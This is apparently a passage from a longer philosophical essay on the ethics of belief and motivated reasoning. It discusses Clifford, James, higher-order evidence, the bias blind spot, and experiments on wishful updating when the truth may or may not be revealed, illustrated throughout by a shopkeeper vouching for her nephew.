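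The essay's rule is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". It doesn't mention motives. An honest shopkeeper who overlooked the camera also believed on insufficient evidence, so she broke the rule just as the aunt did. Clifford's more specific complaint about the shipowner is that he stifled his doubts and "knowingly and willingly worked himself into that frame of mind". An owner who paid for a survey and got a careless one might hold the same false belief without having stifled any doubts. So only the complaint about stifled doubts, and not the rule about evidence, separates motivated error from honest error.

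One could object that the owner was at fault for sending the ship, whatever he believed, because he could have felt certain and still had her examined. Clifford agrees that he had that duty but doubts that he could have done it properly, since someone who holds a belief, or merely wants to hold one, can't investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. If so, a better remedy is to have somebody else inspect the ship.

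### When James lets a wish decide

Clifford presented the essay to the Metaphysical Society, a British debating club, in 1876. It drew sharp criticism from Matthew Arnold among others, according to Bivona, in *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*. The best-known reply came twenty years later from the American philosopher William James. People often remember James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), as giving permission to believe whatever one likes, but his conditions are strict. He calls a choice between two hypotheses an option, and says that our "passional nature" may decide it only when all of the following are true:

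- **It is living.** Both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities, which James measures by willingness to act on them.
- **It is forced.** There is no way of standing outside the choice. "Accept this truth or go without it" is forced, but "call my theory true or call it false" is not, because one can decline to judge.
- **It is momentous.** An option is trivial if the chance will come again, if little depends on it, or if one can reverse the decision later. James's example of a momentous one is an invitation to join a North Pole expedition.
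- **Intellectual grounds cannot decide it.** This has to follow from the nature of the question.

When all four conditions hold, James says that feeling not only may but must decide, because leaving the question open is also a decision made by feeling. He argues that we have two separate duties, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that they can conflict. Someone who never believes anything without proof will make few mistakes but will also miss truths. James thinks Clifford simply fears being fooled more than most people do.

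The shipowner fails the last condition, since he could have had the hull surveyed. The shopkeeper's option is not forced, because she could write that the till was never short and that her nephew knew about the camera, and leave the conclusion to the employer. The employer must either hire the nephew or not, but can hire him without believing he is honest. Clifford himself says it is often our duty to act on probabilities when the evidence is too weak for belief. James also defends a right to believe "at our own risk", but the emigrants bore the risk of the shipowner's belief.

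A fact can leave no trace and still fail to meet James's last condition. A year of footage fails to reveal a careful thief only because he knows about the camera, and someone could still test him where he thinks nobody is looking. James has in mind religion, morality, and cases where believing something helps to make it true. For example, people who assume that a new acquaintance likes them often make that person like them. Similarly, a few robbers can loot a whole train because no passenger trusts the others to resist. If the passengers trusted one another, nobody would try to rob the train.

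James agrees that we should aim for dispassionate judgment when nothing forces us to choose, as in nearly all of science. Yet he thinks a person with no interest in the result makes a hopeless investigator. The best investigator, in his view, eagerly wants one side to be right but is equally nervous about being deceived, so a wish doesn't by itself disqualify someone from judging.

### Is the origin of a belief evidence about it?

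Suppose the shopkeeper now realises that she would have thought of the camera at once if her assistant had been a stranger. One view is that this shouldn't make her less confident in her nephew, because rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake, and the idea was correct.

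The objection relies on the difference between the causes of a belief and the reasons for it. White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with this difference. If I think a friend's baby is a boy because I remember that his name is Owen, my memory is both the cause of my belief and a reason for it. Someone who tells a billionaire "you only believe that because you're rich" has named a cause that is not a reason. On this view, pointing out that cause doesn't make the billionaire's reasons any better or worse.

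Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses a milder case, from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences true by meaning alone from sentences that depend on how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he might accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin advised people in this position to consider themselves lucky that their upbringing had led them to the truth.

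Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even the plainest signs of error. If you learn that a hypnotist made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis is not a fact about Maine. The hypnosis is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well you have handled your other evidence.

In her main example, you take part in an experiment where you watch a short video, read some data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill old people, and leave convinced that it does. The experimenters then email you that they hid subliminal messages in the video for half the subjects, all of whom found the data compelling, and that they won't disclose which half you were in. You can't reasonably argue that pet therapy does work and that you must therefore have been in the half without the messages. The experimenters might also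 have been primed by somebody at some point, but they have no particular reason to think so and needn't worry.

An example with invented numbers shows how much you should worry. Suppose 200 subjects are spread over many such studies. Half are primed, and half of each group sees strong data while the rest see weak data. Primed subjects find everything compelling, and the others judge correctly nine times in ten. All 100 primed subjects are convinced, 50 of them by strong data. Of the 100 unprimed subjects, 50 are convinced, 45 of them by strong data. So 95 of the 150 convinced subjects, or 63 percent, saw strong data. Without the email, you could have been 90 percent confident that your data were strong. Also, 100 of the 150 convinced subjects were primed, so being convinced should make you think it more likely than not that you were primed.

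### How much independent reassurance a person needs

Vavova draws the Good Independent Reason Principle from such cases. Under this principle, you must revise your confidence in something to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it, insofar as you can. "Independent" means that the reason can't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. "Mistaken" covers being irrational or unreliable as well as being wrong.

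White considers a stricter rule, that you must have independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken. He rejects it because nobody could satisfy it for all their beliefs at once, so it would lead to general scepticism. He concludes that we must sometimes be allowed to trust our own reasoning without independent support. Vavova agrees that the strict rule is too demanding, but thinks her weaker rule avoids the problem because it doesn't apply merely because you could be wrong. It does apply if, for example, a coin toss decided whether you were primed.

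White and Vavova also disagree about what makes Cohen's discovery worrying. White attributes the worry to disagreement, since other intelligent people, at Harvard, reached the opposite conclusion from the same arguments. Vavova points out that a dictator could brainwash everybody into the same opinion. Nobody would disagree, but anyone who learned of the brainwashing would still have reason for doubt. This seems right, and it matters in an organisation where everyone has the same stake, because their agreement is no reassurance.

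Under Vavova's principle, Cohen's position depends on what else he knew. He had thought Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy, and their graduates could not both be right about the distinction, so he had as much reason to suspect himself as them. If he had known, independently of his views on the distinction, that Harvard's professors were far more charismatic and Oxford's were dull, he could reasonably have thought that Harvard students were more likely to be copying their teachers.

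A different defence of Cohen is permissivism, the view that the same evidence can support more than one rational conclusion. If the Oxford and Harvard answers are both reasonable, it may not matter that he would have given the other one elsewhere. Permissivism is less helpful in defending beliefs shaped by wishes. Vavova notes that people can still break their own standards of reasoning, and that learning about a bias can be evidence that they have. Following her own standards, the shopkeeper would have asked about the camera if the assistant had been anyone else.

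Learning the origin of a belief can also matter without requiring the believer to give it up. A theist who learns that her faith is due to her upbringing might reasonably become slightly less confident, and Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that such information can by itself weaken her justification. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes grey cases, in which the discovery is a cause for worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. It may still be a reason to act on the worry. If the shipowner had noticed how much he wanted to avoid paying for repairs, he should have paid someone to inspect the ship, though he needn't have concluded that it was unsound.

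### Why a wish is worse than an upbringing

Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures, in *How Irrelevant Influences Bias Belief* (2015), distinguish the influence of a person's position, such as their school or home town, from the influence of wanting a particular conclusion. A position can affect beliefs by affecting what evidence a person meets. Someone raised by two doctors may believe in vaccines for that reason, but may also have heard better arguments for them than most people have. Wanting a conclusion adds nothing to what a person knows about it, and favours the same answer whether or not it is true. Discovering that a wish influenced a belief is therefore more worrying than discovering that an upbringing did, and it also shows in which direction to correct the belief.

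The distinction isn't entirely clear, since parents can pass on wishes along with information, and the shopkeeper who is fond of her nephew has also known him for years.

In practice, people suspect a motive when they notice that a belief suits the person who holds it. Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, gives the examples of a billionaire who thinks income tax is theft, and a conservative judge who thinks she sets her politics aside and follows the plain meaning of statutes, but whose readings reliably support her politics. Worsnip stipulates that both are sincere and have fairly sophisticated arguments. The convenience of their beliefs still makes it likely that their interests biased their thinking, so Worsnip holds that noticing it should usually lower their confidence. Philosophers who disagree say that noticing it should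 change only the billionaire's view of his own rationality, not his view of taxation.

That second position is hard to maintain in practice, because the billionaire would have to say, "I have probably misjudged these arguments, but I'm as sure of their conclusion as ever."

Many honest people happen to hold beliefs that suit them, so one convenient opinion is weak evidence of motivated error. The judge's pattern is stronger evidence. If the plain meaning of a statute favoured her side half the time, the chance of 20 favourable readings in a row would be about one in a million. But that figure assumes the statutes have no political lean. If conservative legislatures passed most of them, an honest reader could also end up with a one-sided record.

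### What the conviction is worth, and what the arguments are worth

The employer who receives the shopkeeper's letter has a simpler problem than she does, because he only has to decide how much her opinion adds to what he already knew. Suppose 80 percent of applicants are honest, so the odds that an applicant is honest are 4 to 1. Then consider three kinds of referee, with invented figures for how often each would vouch for an honest applicant and for a thief.

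| Referee | Vouches for honest applicants | Vouches for thieves | Employer's odds after the letter | Probability of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful stranger | 90% | 30% | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| A biased aunt | 96% | 80% | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| An aunt who would vouch for him regardless | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

If the aunt would believe in her nephew whether or not he was honest, her belief is no evidence of his honesty. An employer who mistook her for a stranger and then learned the truth should lower his confidence that the nephew is honest from 92 percent to the 80 percent he started with, but no further. It would be the genetic fallacy to conclude that the nephew is probably a thief because his aunt would vouch for him regardless.

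Now suppose her letter also contains an argument. Her nephew once found £200 in a coat she had lent him, and gave it back although he thought she had forgotten it. The employer can confirm this. If 90 percent of honest people would return the money and 30 percent of thieves would, the odds that he is honest rise to 12 to 1. It makes no difference that the employer heard the story from an aunt.

It does matter how she chose the story. Perhaps there were ten such occasions and she reported one on which he behaved well. If the occasions are independent, a thief who returns money 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of returning it at least once in ten, and an honest man is almost certain to. The employer's odds then rise only to about 4.1 to 1, even though the story is true. A biased person's argument keeps its full weight only if the audience knows what else she could have reported.

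### Right for the wrong reason

Clifford thought the shipowner would be just as guilty if his ship were sound. Carter and McKenna, in *Skepticism Motivated* (2020), reach a related conclusion about knowledge. They imagine an impressionable student, Tim, who accepts whatever the people around him approve of. His family happens to respect climate science, so he believes that humans are warming the planet. An equally impressionable student whose family dismisses climate science believes the opposite. Tim is right, and he has heard excellent evidence. But Carter and McKenna argue that he doesn't properly base his belief on that evidence, since it persuades him only because his family approves of it. In philosophers' terms, he has propositional justification (good reasons for his belief) but lacks doxastic justification (believing for those reasons).

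One might reply that Tim is deferring to people who know more than he does, as everyone must. Carter and McKenna accept that deferring is often sensible, but say that it depends on why he defers. Trusting climate scientists because they are likely to be right is different from trusting them because they are popular at home.

They also argue more directly that knowledge requires a reliable way of forming beliefs and that politically motivated reasoning is unreliable. In an American survey by Dan Kahan and colleagues, 78 percent of people on the left thought most scientists agreed that global temperatures were rising, against 19 percent on the right. On the right, 37 percent thought most scientists agreed that there are safe ways to bury nuclear waste, against 20 percent on the left. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences describe a consensus in favour of both claims, so each side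 was further from the experts on one of them. Anyone who adopts their side's view will be right on some of these questions and wrong on others, and will feel no difference between them. The survey doesn't prove that wishes were responsible, because different news sources could produce the same answers.

Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), argues that bias doesn't always rule out knowledge. Suppose a mother would believe her son innocent of a robbery whatever came out at his trial. The court then sees footage of him at an airport 500 miles away at the time of the crime, and the jurors come to know that he is innocent. The mother has watched the same footage and understood it just as well, so it would be odd to deny that she knows it too.

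This fits Kelly's general view of bias as a systematic departure from a norm, since a person can tend to depart from the norms of good reasoning without doing so every time. Carter and McKenna could answer that she knows only if the footage is part of what supports her belief. This condition is fair, but it is hard to see how she or anyone else could check it, because she would feel certain either way. The jurors can disregard her certainty and look at the footage without settling the question.

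### Self-deception without a plan

Clifford blamed the shipowner partly for acting knowingly. Mele's account of self-deception, set out most fully in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), requires no such intention. In one of Mele's examples, Sid is fond of a classmate, Roz, and wants her to love him. When she refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he concludes that she is playing hard to get. Sid does not first accept that she isn't interested and then try to hide it from himself.

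To explain how this happens, Mele borrows a theory from the psychologists James Friedrich, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman. In their theory, people stop testing an idea once they are confident enough to accept it, and how confident they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be for them. Mele's example is an intelligence officer accused of treason. His parents would find it terrible to believe he was guilty if he wasn't, while his colleagues would be in danger if they wrongly trusted him. Suppose the evidence makes his guilt 70 percent likely. If the parents need 95 percent to accept it and the colleagues need 60, the colleagues will believe he is a traitor and the parents won't. This account is close to Rigoli's unconscious wager, and it doesn't require the parents to plan anything.

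If Mele is right, fewer people knowingly stifle their doubts than Clifford supposed. Clifford's shipowner may still be responsible, because he knew what the repairs would cost and how many lives depended on the ship, and that was reason enough to distrust his own relief.

Mele also proposes testing a belief by asking whether impartial people of similar ability, given the same data, would have reached the same conclusion. The test works well for Sid, since hardly anyone without a stake would think that Roz was in love with him. It works less well for the shopkeeper. If most strangers would also overlook the camera, and so agree with her, she would pass even if love for her nephew kept her from thinking of it.

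### Why looking inward doesn't help

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross tested how well people judge their own bias. In their first study, people read neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure, and rated how far they themselves and other people showed each one. Stanford students rated themselves as less susceptible than the average American. Students in a seminar also rated themselves as less susceptible than their classmates, and airport travellers did the same relative to their fellow travellers. People didn't claim this advantage for procrastination, which is easy to notice in oneself, or for fear of public speaking, which suggests that they weren't just flattering themselves in general.

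In a second study, students compared themselves with other students on various good and bad qualities, and most rated themselves better than average. The experimenters then told them that people tend to overrate themselves in this way, and asked how accurate their ratings had been. Of those who had rated themselves above average, 63 percent said their ratings were accurate and 13 percent said they had been too modest.

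Some of those students were surely right, and the driving example of Benoît and Dubra showed that most people can rationally think themselves better than average. In the third study, students took a supposed test of social intelligence and received made-up scores. Those with low scores tended to think the test was poor, which can also be reasonable, because if you have good grounds for thinking yourself perceptive, a test that gives you a low mark is probably a worse test. The students' judgments about bias are harder to defend, because they saw bias when a fellow student judged the test in a self-serving way and none when they did the same thing themselves.

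Pronin and colleagues explain the blind spot by saying that we judge other people's bias by what they do, but judge our own by looking inward for a biased thought. When we look inward, we find the reasons that came to mind, because those are conscious, but not the process that selected them. The shopkeeper correctly remembers checking a year of takings, but she doesn't remember failing to think about the camera.

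In the 1970s Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people can give a sincere but wrong account of their reasons, even when they have no motive to get it wrong. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had made any difference.

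People sometimes recognise their own motives in hindsight. In *Confessions of a Motivated Reasoner*, the philosopher who writes as joshdmay describes once arguing in defence of eating meat. The author now thinks a desire to keep eating it, and to avoid awkwardness at dinner parties, shaped those arguments. Other ethicists would not have accepted "I like steak" as a reason, so the author needed better-sounding ones. The author did not notice this at the time, and seems to have recognised it later much as an outsider would, by seeing how well the conclusion suited the person who reached it.

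### Accusing other people of bias

The blind spot also affects anyone who dismisses an opponent as biased. Nathan Ballantyne, in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), asks when it is reasonable to keep one's own opinion on these grounds. If my opponent is probably biased but I am just as likely to be, I have reason to trust both of us less and no reason to prefer my view. I need evidence that they are more biased than I am on this particular subject, and Ballantyne doubts that we have such evidence as often as we suppose.

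One common but especially weak ground for accusing someone of bias is that they are wrong. Kelly points out that anyone with an opinion will tend to see bias in those who disagree, because those people seem to keep departing from the truth. Some of the bias blind spot is therefore an ordinary result of having opinions, but each side can also make the accusation with equal confidence. Under Vavova's principle, neither side may use the disputed opinion to clear itself of bias.

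The other weak ground is having examined one's own mind and found no bias. In Pronin's second study, 76 percent of those who had shown the pattern denied overrating themselves. Suppose that 76 percent of biased people in general, and 95 percent of unbiased people, find no bias when they look. Someone who began with an even chance of being biased, and who looks and finds none, should put the chance of being unbiased at 56 percent.

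Better grounds come from outside the dispute, such as who stands to gain from each answer, or how each person has judged similar cases in which they had no stake. These can favour one side or count against both. Suppose the father of a rival applicant writes to the employer that no aunt can be objective about her nephew, and that there was a camera over the till. The father has a stake too, so the employer should give his opinion of the nephew no more weight than the aunt's. But the employer can check the claim about the camera by telephoning the shop.

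## Experiments that vary whether the truth will be revealed

The formal models predict that the shopkeeper would judge her nephew more realistically if she expected to hear next week how he had behaved. In *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, Drobner (2020) tested that prediction. He told some people that they would soon learn the truth about themselves, and told others that they never would.

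### One hint about a quiz

Two hundred students in Munich took a quiz of 15 visual puzzles, similar to those in an IQ test. A computer then sorted them into groups of four and asked each student how likely they were to have come first, second, third or fourth in their group. Under the payment rules, students earned the most by answering honestly. Drobner converted the four probabilities into an expected rank, which was 2.5 for a student who thought all four places equally likely.

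Half the students then read that they would see their true rank at the end of the session, and the other half read that they would not. This announcement came after the quiz and the first estimates, so it couldn't have affected either. Drobner also varied the pay for each puzzle at random to stop students from working out their rank from their earnings. The computer then gave each student one hint by picking another member of the group at random and revealing which of the two had scored higher. The students then estimated their chances again.

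Bayes' rule gives the correct response to this hint for any starting belief. A student at 2.5 should move to 1.67 after good news and to 3.33 after bad news, a shift of 0.83 places either way. A student who already expected to come last should move much less after bad news. Drobner compared how far students moved with how far they should have moved, and fitted a line to each set of results. A slope of 1 would mean that students who should have moved one place further did so, while a slope of 0 would mean that how far students moved was unrelated to how far they should have moved.

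| What students expected | Slope after good news | Slope after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Never to learn their rank | 0.665 | 0.076 |
| To learn it at the end | 0.530 | 0.645 |

Three of the slopes are fairly similar. The exception is for students who had bad news and expected never to learn their rank.

The students who expected no answer marked themselves down after bad news by about a third of a place, almost regardless of what the hint was worth, which is why the figure for them is only 0.076. On Drobner's fitted lines, a student who should have dropped 0.83 places dropped 0.38 if no answer was coming and 0.58 if one was. A student who should have dropped only 0.3 places dropped 0.34 if no answer was coming, which is slightly too much, and 0.23 if one was.

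Some of them also seem to have changed their minds about how much the quiz mattered. Before anyone saw their rank, Drobner asked how important performance on it was for success at university and at work. Among students who would never learn their rank, the odds of a higher rating were about 2.7 times as high after good news as after bad news for university, and 3.2 times as high for work. These figures adjust for differences in quiz scores and starting beliefs. Among students who were about to learn their rank, it made little difference whether the news was good or bad. A student who downgrades the quiz protects one belief by adjusting another, as the shopkeeper does when she decides that her till miscounts.

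### How firm the result is

The total bias was small. After the hint, students who would never learn their rank had an average expected rank of 2.376, compared with 2.423 under Bayes' rule. If there were no real effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in five (p = 0.215). Among students who would learn their rank, the two averages were almost identical, at 2.443 and 2.452.

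Students who expected no answer responded differently to good and bad news (p = 0.004), and students who expected an answer showed no significant difference (p = 0.729), but these separate tests don't establish that the two groups differed from each other. When Drobner compared the groups' bad-news slopes directly, the p-value was 0.067, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing the gap between good-news and bad-news slopes across the two groups, using Drobner's standard errors, gives a p-value of about 0.07. The same calculation for the importance ratings gives about 0.17, so the evidence that the announcement affected those ratings is weak.

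Drobner assigned the announcement to whole sessions of 20 students, so anything peculiar about one session affected 20 people at once. There were only ten sessions, and the p-values were calculated as if each student were an independent observation, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat larger than those p-values indicate.

Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reran Drobner's analysis from the raw data. They reproduced every result, found no coding errors, and got similar results after adjusting for age, gender and field of study. They then looked for students who had misunderstood the hint, and found that 87 of the 200 gave some probability to an impossible rank. Many thought they might have come first after hearing that someone in their group had beaten them, and others thought they might be last after hearing that they had beaten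 someone.

Without those 87, the bad-news slope for students who expected no answer rises from 0.076 to 0.442. It no longer differs significantly from the good-news slope, and the effect on importance ratings is no longer significant either. Batmanov and Grigoryeva don't think this refutes Drobner, because the sample shrank so much. Only 25 students remain in the group that matters most, and their slope is so uncertain that it could plausibly be 0 or 1.

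Clinging to first place after bad news seems to reflect ordinary confusion about probability more than wishful thinking. After bad news, 25 of the 50 students who expected no answer made this error, as did 23 of the 50 who expected one. Wishful thinking could also produce the error, but then the prospect of an answer should have made more difference. Excluding these students therefore probably doesn't remove the wishful thinkers the experiment was looking for. Still, an experiment in which nearly half the subjects are confused is a weak basis for a fine comparison of slopes.

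### Taking away the stake

Another gap in Drobner's design is that everyone cared, at least a little, about doing well. Students who expected to see their rank may have thought harder about the hint, as an honest person might. In *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, Drobner and Goerg (2021) instead told all 419 subjects that the truth would never be revealed, and varied how much it mattered to them.

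Subjects took a similar quiz and estimated their chance of being in the top half. Then some, chosen at random, read an article saying that IQ tests predict income and health well, while the others read one arguing that the tests don't measure intelligence properly. Everyone received two signals, each right two times in three. Drobner and Goerg calculated how much weight people gave to each kind of signal, where 1 is the weight Bayes' rule requires.

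| Article | Weight on good signals | Weight on bad signals |
|---|---|---|
| IQ tests matter | 0.796 | 0.477 |
| IQ tests don't matter | 0.642 | 0.619 |

Suppose someone starts at 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, one good signal should take them to 67 percent and one bad signal to 33. With the weights in the first row they would go to 63 or 42 percent, and with those in the second row to 61 or 39. The asymmetry differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.025). So people who don't expect an answer favour good news only if they also care what the answer is.

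This is better evidence than the first experiment, because the sample was twice as large and Drobner and Goerg assigned the articles person by person and registered their plan in advance. But the results aren't fully consistent. If people overweight good signals, the effect should be clear among those who received one good and one bad signal, because a fair reader would end up near where they started. Among those 194 people, the article in favour of IQ tests raised final beliefs by only about half a percentage point, compared with 8 points among people with two good signals. In Drobner's first experiment, the difference between the groups came mainly from people who received bad news. Both experiments are evidence that people with a stake can favour good news, but they conflict on whether people do this by giving good news too much weight or bad news too little.

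Again, the more bad signals people received, the less important they rated the quiz and the less effort they said they had put into it. An exploratory analysis suggests that this came mostly from people whose final estimates were more pessimistic than Bayes' rule required. Perhaps people who can't talk themselves out of a bad result decide instead that it doesn't matter. If so, a reviewer who checked only whether people had accepted the bad news would miss this other response to it.

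### Truth that comes late, and truth that people forget

Drobner compared learning the truth within the hour with never learning it. Many real cases fall in between, like that of the businesswoman with the failing company. In *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution* (Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, 2025), people received noisy signals about how well they had done on IQ-type puzzles and learned their true rank four weeks later. They gave less weight to unfavourable signals than to favourable ones.

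A guaranteed answer seems to do little to reduce wishful thinking if it is a month away. This suggests that wishful thinking depends on how soon people will learn the answer, as well as whether they will. People may be about as optimistic about a project when its review is due next year as when no review is planned. This conclusion depends on comparing separate experiments, though, and Drobner's students were a different group of people in a different setting.

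Delay also gives people time to forget. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, tracked people's beliefs after they received feedback on an IQ test. Good feedback had a lasting effect, while bad feedback lowered people's opinions of themselves only temporarily and was remembered less well. Measuring beliefs only on the day of the feedback would have shown no bias. Paying people for accurate beliefs reduced the bias.

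People can also remember a result but misremember how reliable it was. In *The motivated memory of noise*, Hagenbach, Jacquemet and Sternal (2025) kept reminding people of the message they had received about their intelligence, so they couldn't forget it, but reminded only some of them how reliable the message was. Among people who had received bad news, those who weren't reminded of its reliability reported that it was less informative than those who were. In terms of Bayes' rule, they remembered the evidence but not the likelihood ratio. The shopkeeper could likewise keep a perfect record of every shortfall in the till and, a year later, sincerely recall that the till had never been very accurate. A note written when she bought it, recording how often it miscounts, would give her some protection.

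People can remain overconfident even after repeatedly learning the truth, so the effect of revealing it needn't be permanent. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed in a series of tournaments for high rewards and learned after each one how they had done relative to others. The managers still predicted better results than they went on to get. They also remembered their past results as better than they were, and those with rosier memories tended to be more overconfident. Because the study didn't assign memories at random, rosy memories could be a cause of overconfidence or a result of it.

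### A mixed record

Drobner designed the experiment partly to explain why psychologists and neuroscientists get different results from economists. Psychologists and neuroscientists typically ask people how likely they are to suffer something like cancer or a burglary, tell them the average risk, and ask again. Participants cannot find out during the session whether they will get cancer. Of the 15 such studies Drobner lists, 14 found that people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. Economists typically ask people about their performance on a test that the experimenter has already marked. Their eight studies include optimistic, neutral and pessimistic results.

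The pattern fits the idea that people are more realistic when they may learn the answer, but the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. Critics have also argued that ordinary Bayesian updating could produce the psychologists' results without any wishful thinking.

Only one economics study in Drobner's list, a 2019 experiment by Alexander Coutts, explicitly promised subjects that they would learn the truth. Its subjects gave *more* weight to bad news. They may have been bracing themselves against disappointment. Other research that Drobner cites found that people become more pessimistic about a medical test when the result is due soon, and that voters lose confidence in their candidate as election day approaches.

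Bracing makes it harder to detect a hidden wish by telling people that the truth will be revealed. If the shopkeeper's confidence in her nephew falls when she hears this, she may have been indulging a wish earlier, or she may have been honest earlier and now be protecting herself from disappointment. The drop shows that her feelings affect her beliefs, but not which of the two opinions is honest.

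Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, looked for the same bias where only money was at stake. Subjects saw balls drawn from one of two urns and had to judge which urn it was. They knew each urn's contents and the starting chance of each urn, which ranged from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6. For some subjects, one urn carried a larger bonus. Someone who will win a bonus if the urn is blue may hedge by deliberately understating the chance of blue, to earn something for an accurate guess if the urn is red. Barron measured each person's tendency to hedge and corrected for it.

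People whose bonus depended on the answer responded about equally to good and bad draws. On average they came close to Bayes' rule, though individuals varied a lot, and Barron found no sizeable subgroup who favoured good news. So a financial interest doesn't automatically bias how people interpret evidence. The result may depend on how explicit the evidence was in Barron's experiment. Everybody knew exactly how strongly a blue ball counted as evidence, whereas the shopkeeper has to judge for herself how much weight to give a rumour, so her wishes have more opportunity to influence her.

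### Raising the price of being wrong

The formal models also imply that people should be more accurate when errors have worse consequences. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a series of experiments with 1,714 people in total.

In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam were connected to a device that gave mild electric shocks. A striped patch appeared on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt was dangerous, and in others a right tilt was. A dangerous patch led to a shock one time in three, whatever the person answered. People identified 72.3 percent of the safe patches correctly but only 68.6 percent of the dangerous ones, which suggests that they tended to see what they hoped to see. In three online experiments that replaced the shocks with losses of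 money, the gaps were about 17, 4 and 8 percentage points. In all four experiments the gap was larger when the pattern was harder to see.

The experimenters varied the reward for a correct answer, from €1 to €20 in the first experiment and from 5p to £10 in some of the others. In the first three experiments, the larger reward did not reduce the gap. People did care about the money, since they took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but the patch had already vanished, so thinking harder could not make it clearer.

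The fourth experiment showed people 100 red and blue dots and gave them up to 40 seconds to say which colour was more common, so they could improve their accuracy by counting. The larger reward reduced wishful thinking among people who said they sometimes counted the dots, but not among those who said they never did. People chose whether to count, so this comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups. Even so, it suggests that a reward for accuracy works mainly by getting people to collect better evidence, rather than by making them more honest with themselves about the evidence they have.

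This counts against the simplest reading of the formal models, including the illustration in which the shopkeeper's belief became more realistic as the consequences of being found wrong grew more serious. It also suggests that penalties may not correct beliefs about facts for which better evidence isn't available. Fining the shopkeeper for false references might get her to test her nephew where he thinks nobody is looking. But if she can only watch more footage of him under the camera, the fine may not change what she believes. Zimmermann's result, in which payment did reduce a bias in memory, is a reason not to generalize too far. Glancing at a patch is quick and perhaps automatic, and people may have more control over what they try to remember.

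The shock experiment also fits poorly with Drobner's explanation. Any shock came within eight seconds and showed that the patch had been dangerous. People engaged in wishful thinking anyway, so even a few seconds of relief may be enough to motivate it.

A fifth experiment may explain why Barron found no effect. Engelmann and colleagues offered everyone the same range of final payments, but described them to half the group as losses from a starting sum and to the other half as gains. People facing losses were about 14 points better at spotting the patterns they wanted to see, while those hoping for gains were about 5 points worse, possibly because they were hedging. Barron's subjects were also hoping for a gain, in their case a bonus. Fear seems to be a stronger motive than hope, at least in the laboratory, and the aunt who dreads discovering that her nephew is a thief is more like the person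 waiting for a shock than the one hoping for a prize.

### From a group to one person

Random assignment can't show which people a motive affected. Each of Drobner's students received only one announcement and one hint, so nobody can know what that student would have believed after the other announcement.

Drobner and Goerg's results illustrate the difficulty. Among people who read that IQ tests matter, 19 percent ended up at least 90 percent sure of being in the top half, compared with 11 percent of those who read the opposite. If the first article never made anyone less confident, then about 8 in every 19 of the very confident people owed their confidence to it. But all 19 would give the same answer, and probably similar reasons. Some of the 8 would also be right, since half of all subjects were in the top half.

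Testing each person many times under both conditions can reveal more about individuals. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2019) analysed the shock experiment this way in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, an earlier version of the 2024 paper. Each of the 60 people had judged 216 patches, with the dangerous tilt switching back and forth. About 63 percent of them did better on safe patches than on dangerous ones, but the difference was statistically significant for only 8 people. In the later experiments, people who showed more wishful thinking in one half of the rounds tended to show more in the other half, with a correlation of around 0.5. So people do differ in wishful thinking, but measuring this takes a great many trials, and the experimenter has to know the right answer to each one.

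The employer can learn from experiments like these that aunts in the shopkeeper's position tend to be too generous, and roughly by how much, but not whether she was too generous in the one letter she wrote about her nephew.

### Putting a belief out of reach

In all of these experiments, the experimenter decided whether the truth could be revealed, but in ordinary life the believer can often influence this. Justin Friesen, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2015), in *The Psychological Advantage of Unfalsifiability*, studied what people do when facts threaten a view they care about.

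In one experiment, supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage read supposed scientific findings that either favoured their side or went against it. People on both sides were more inclined to call the issue a matter of moral opinion when the findings went against them, and a matter of fact when the findings favoured them. In another, religious people whose beliefs were threatened gave less testable reasons for those beliefs.

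The experimenters decided who read which findings, so the difference between the groups is hard to explain without a motive. Same-sex marriage is partly a moral question, and some people who read an unwelcome finding may have honestly realised that their view never depended on it. But people who read a welcome finding should then have said the same, because whether facts are relevant to a question can't depend on which side they favour.

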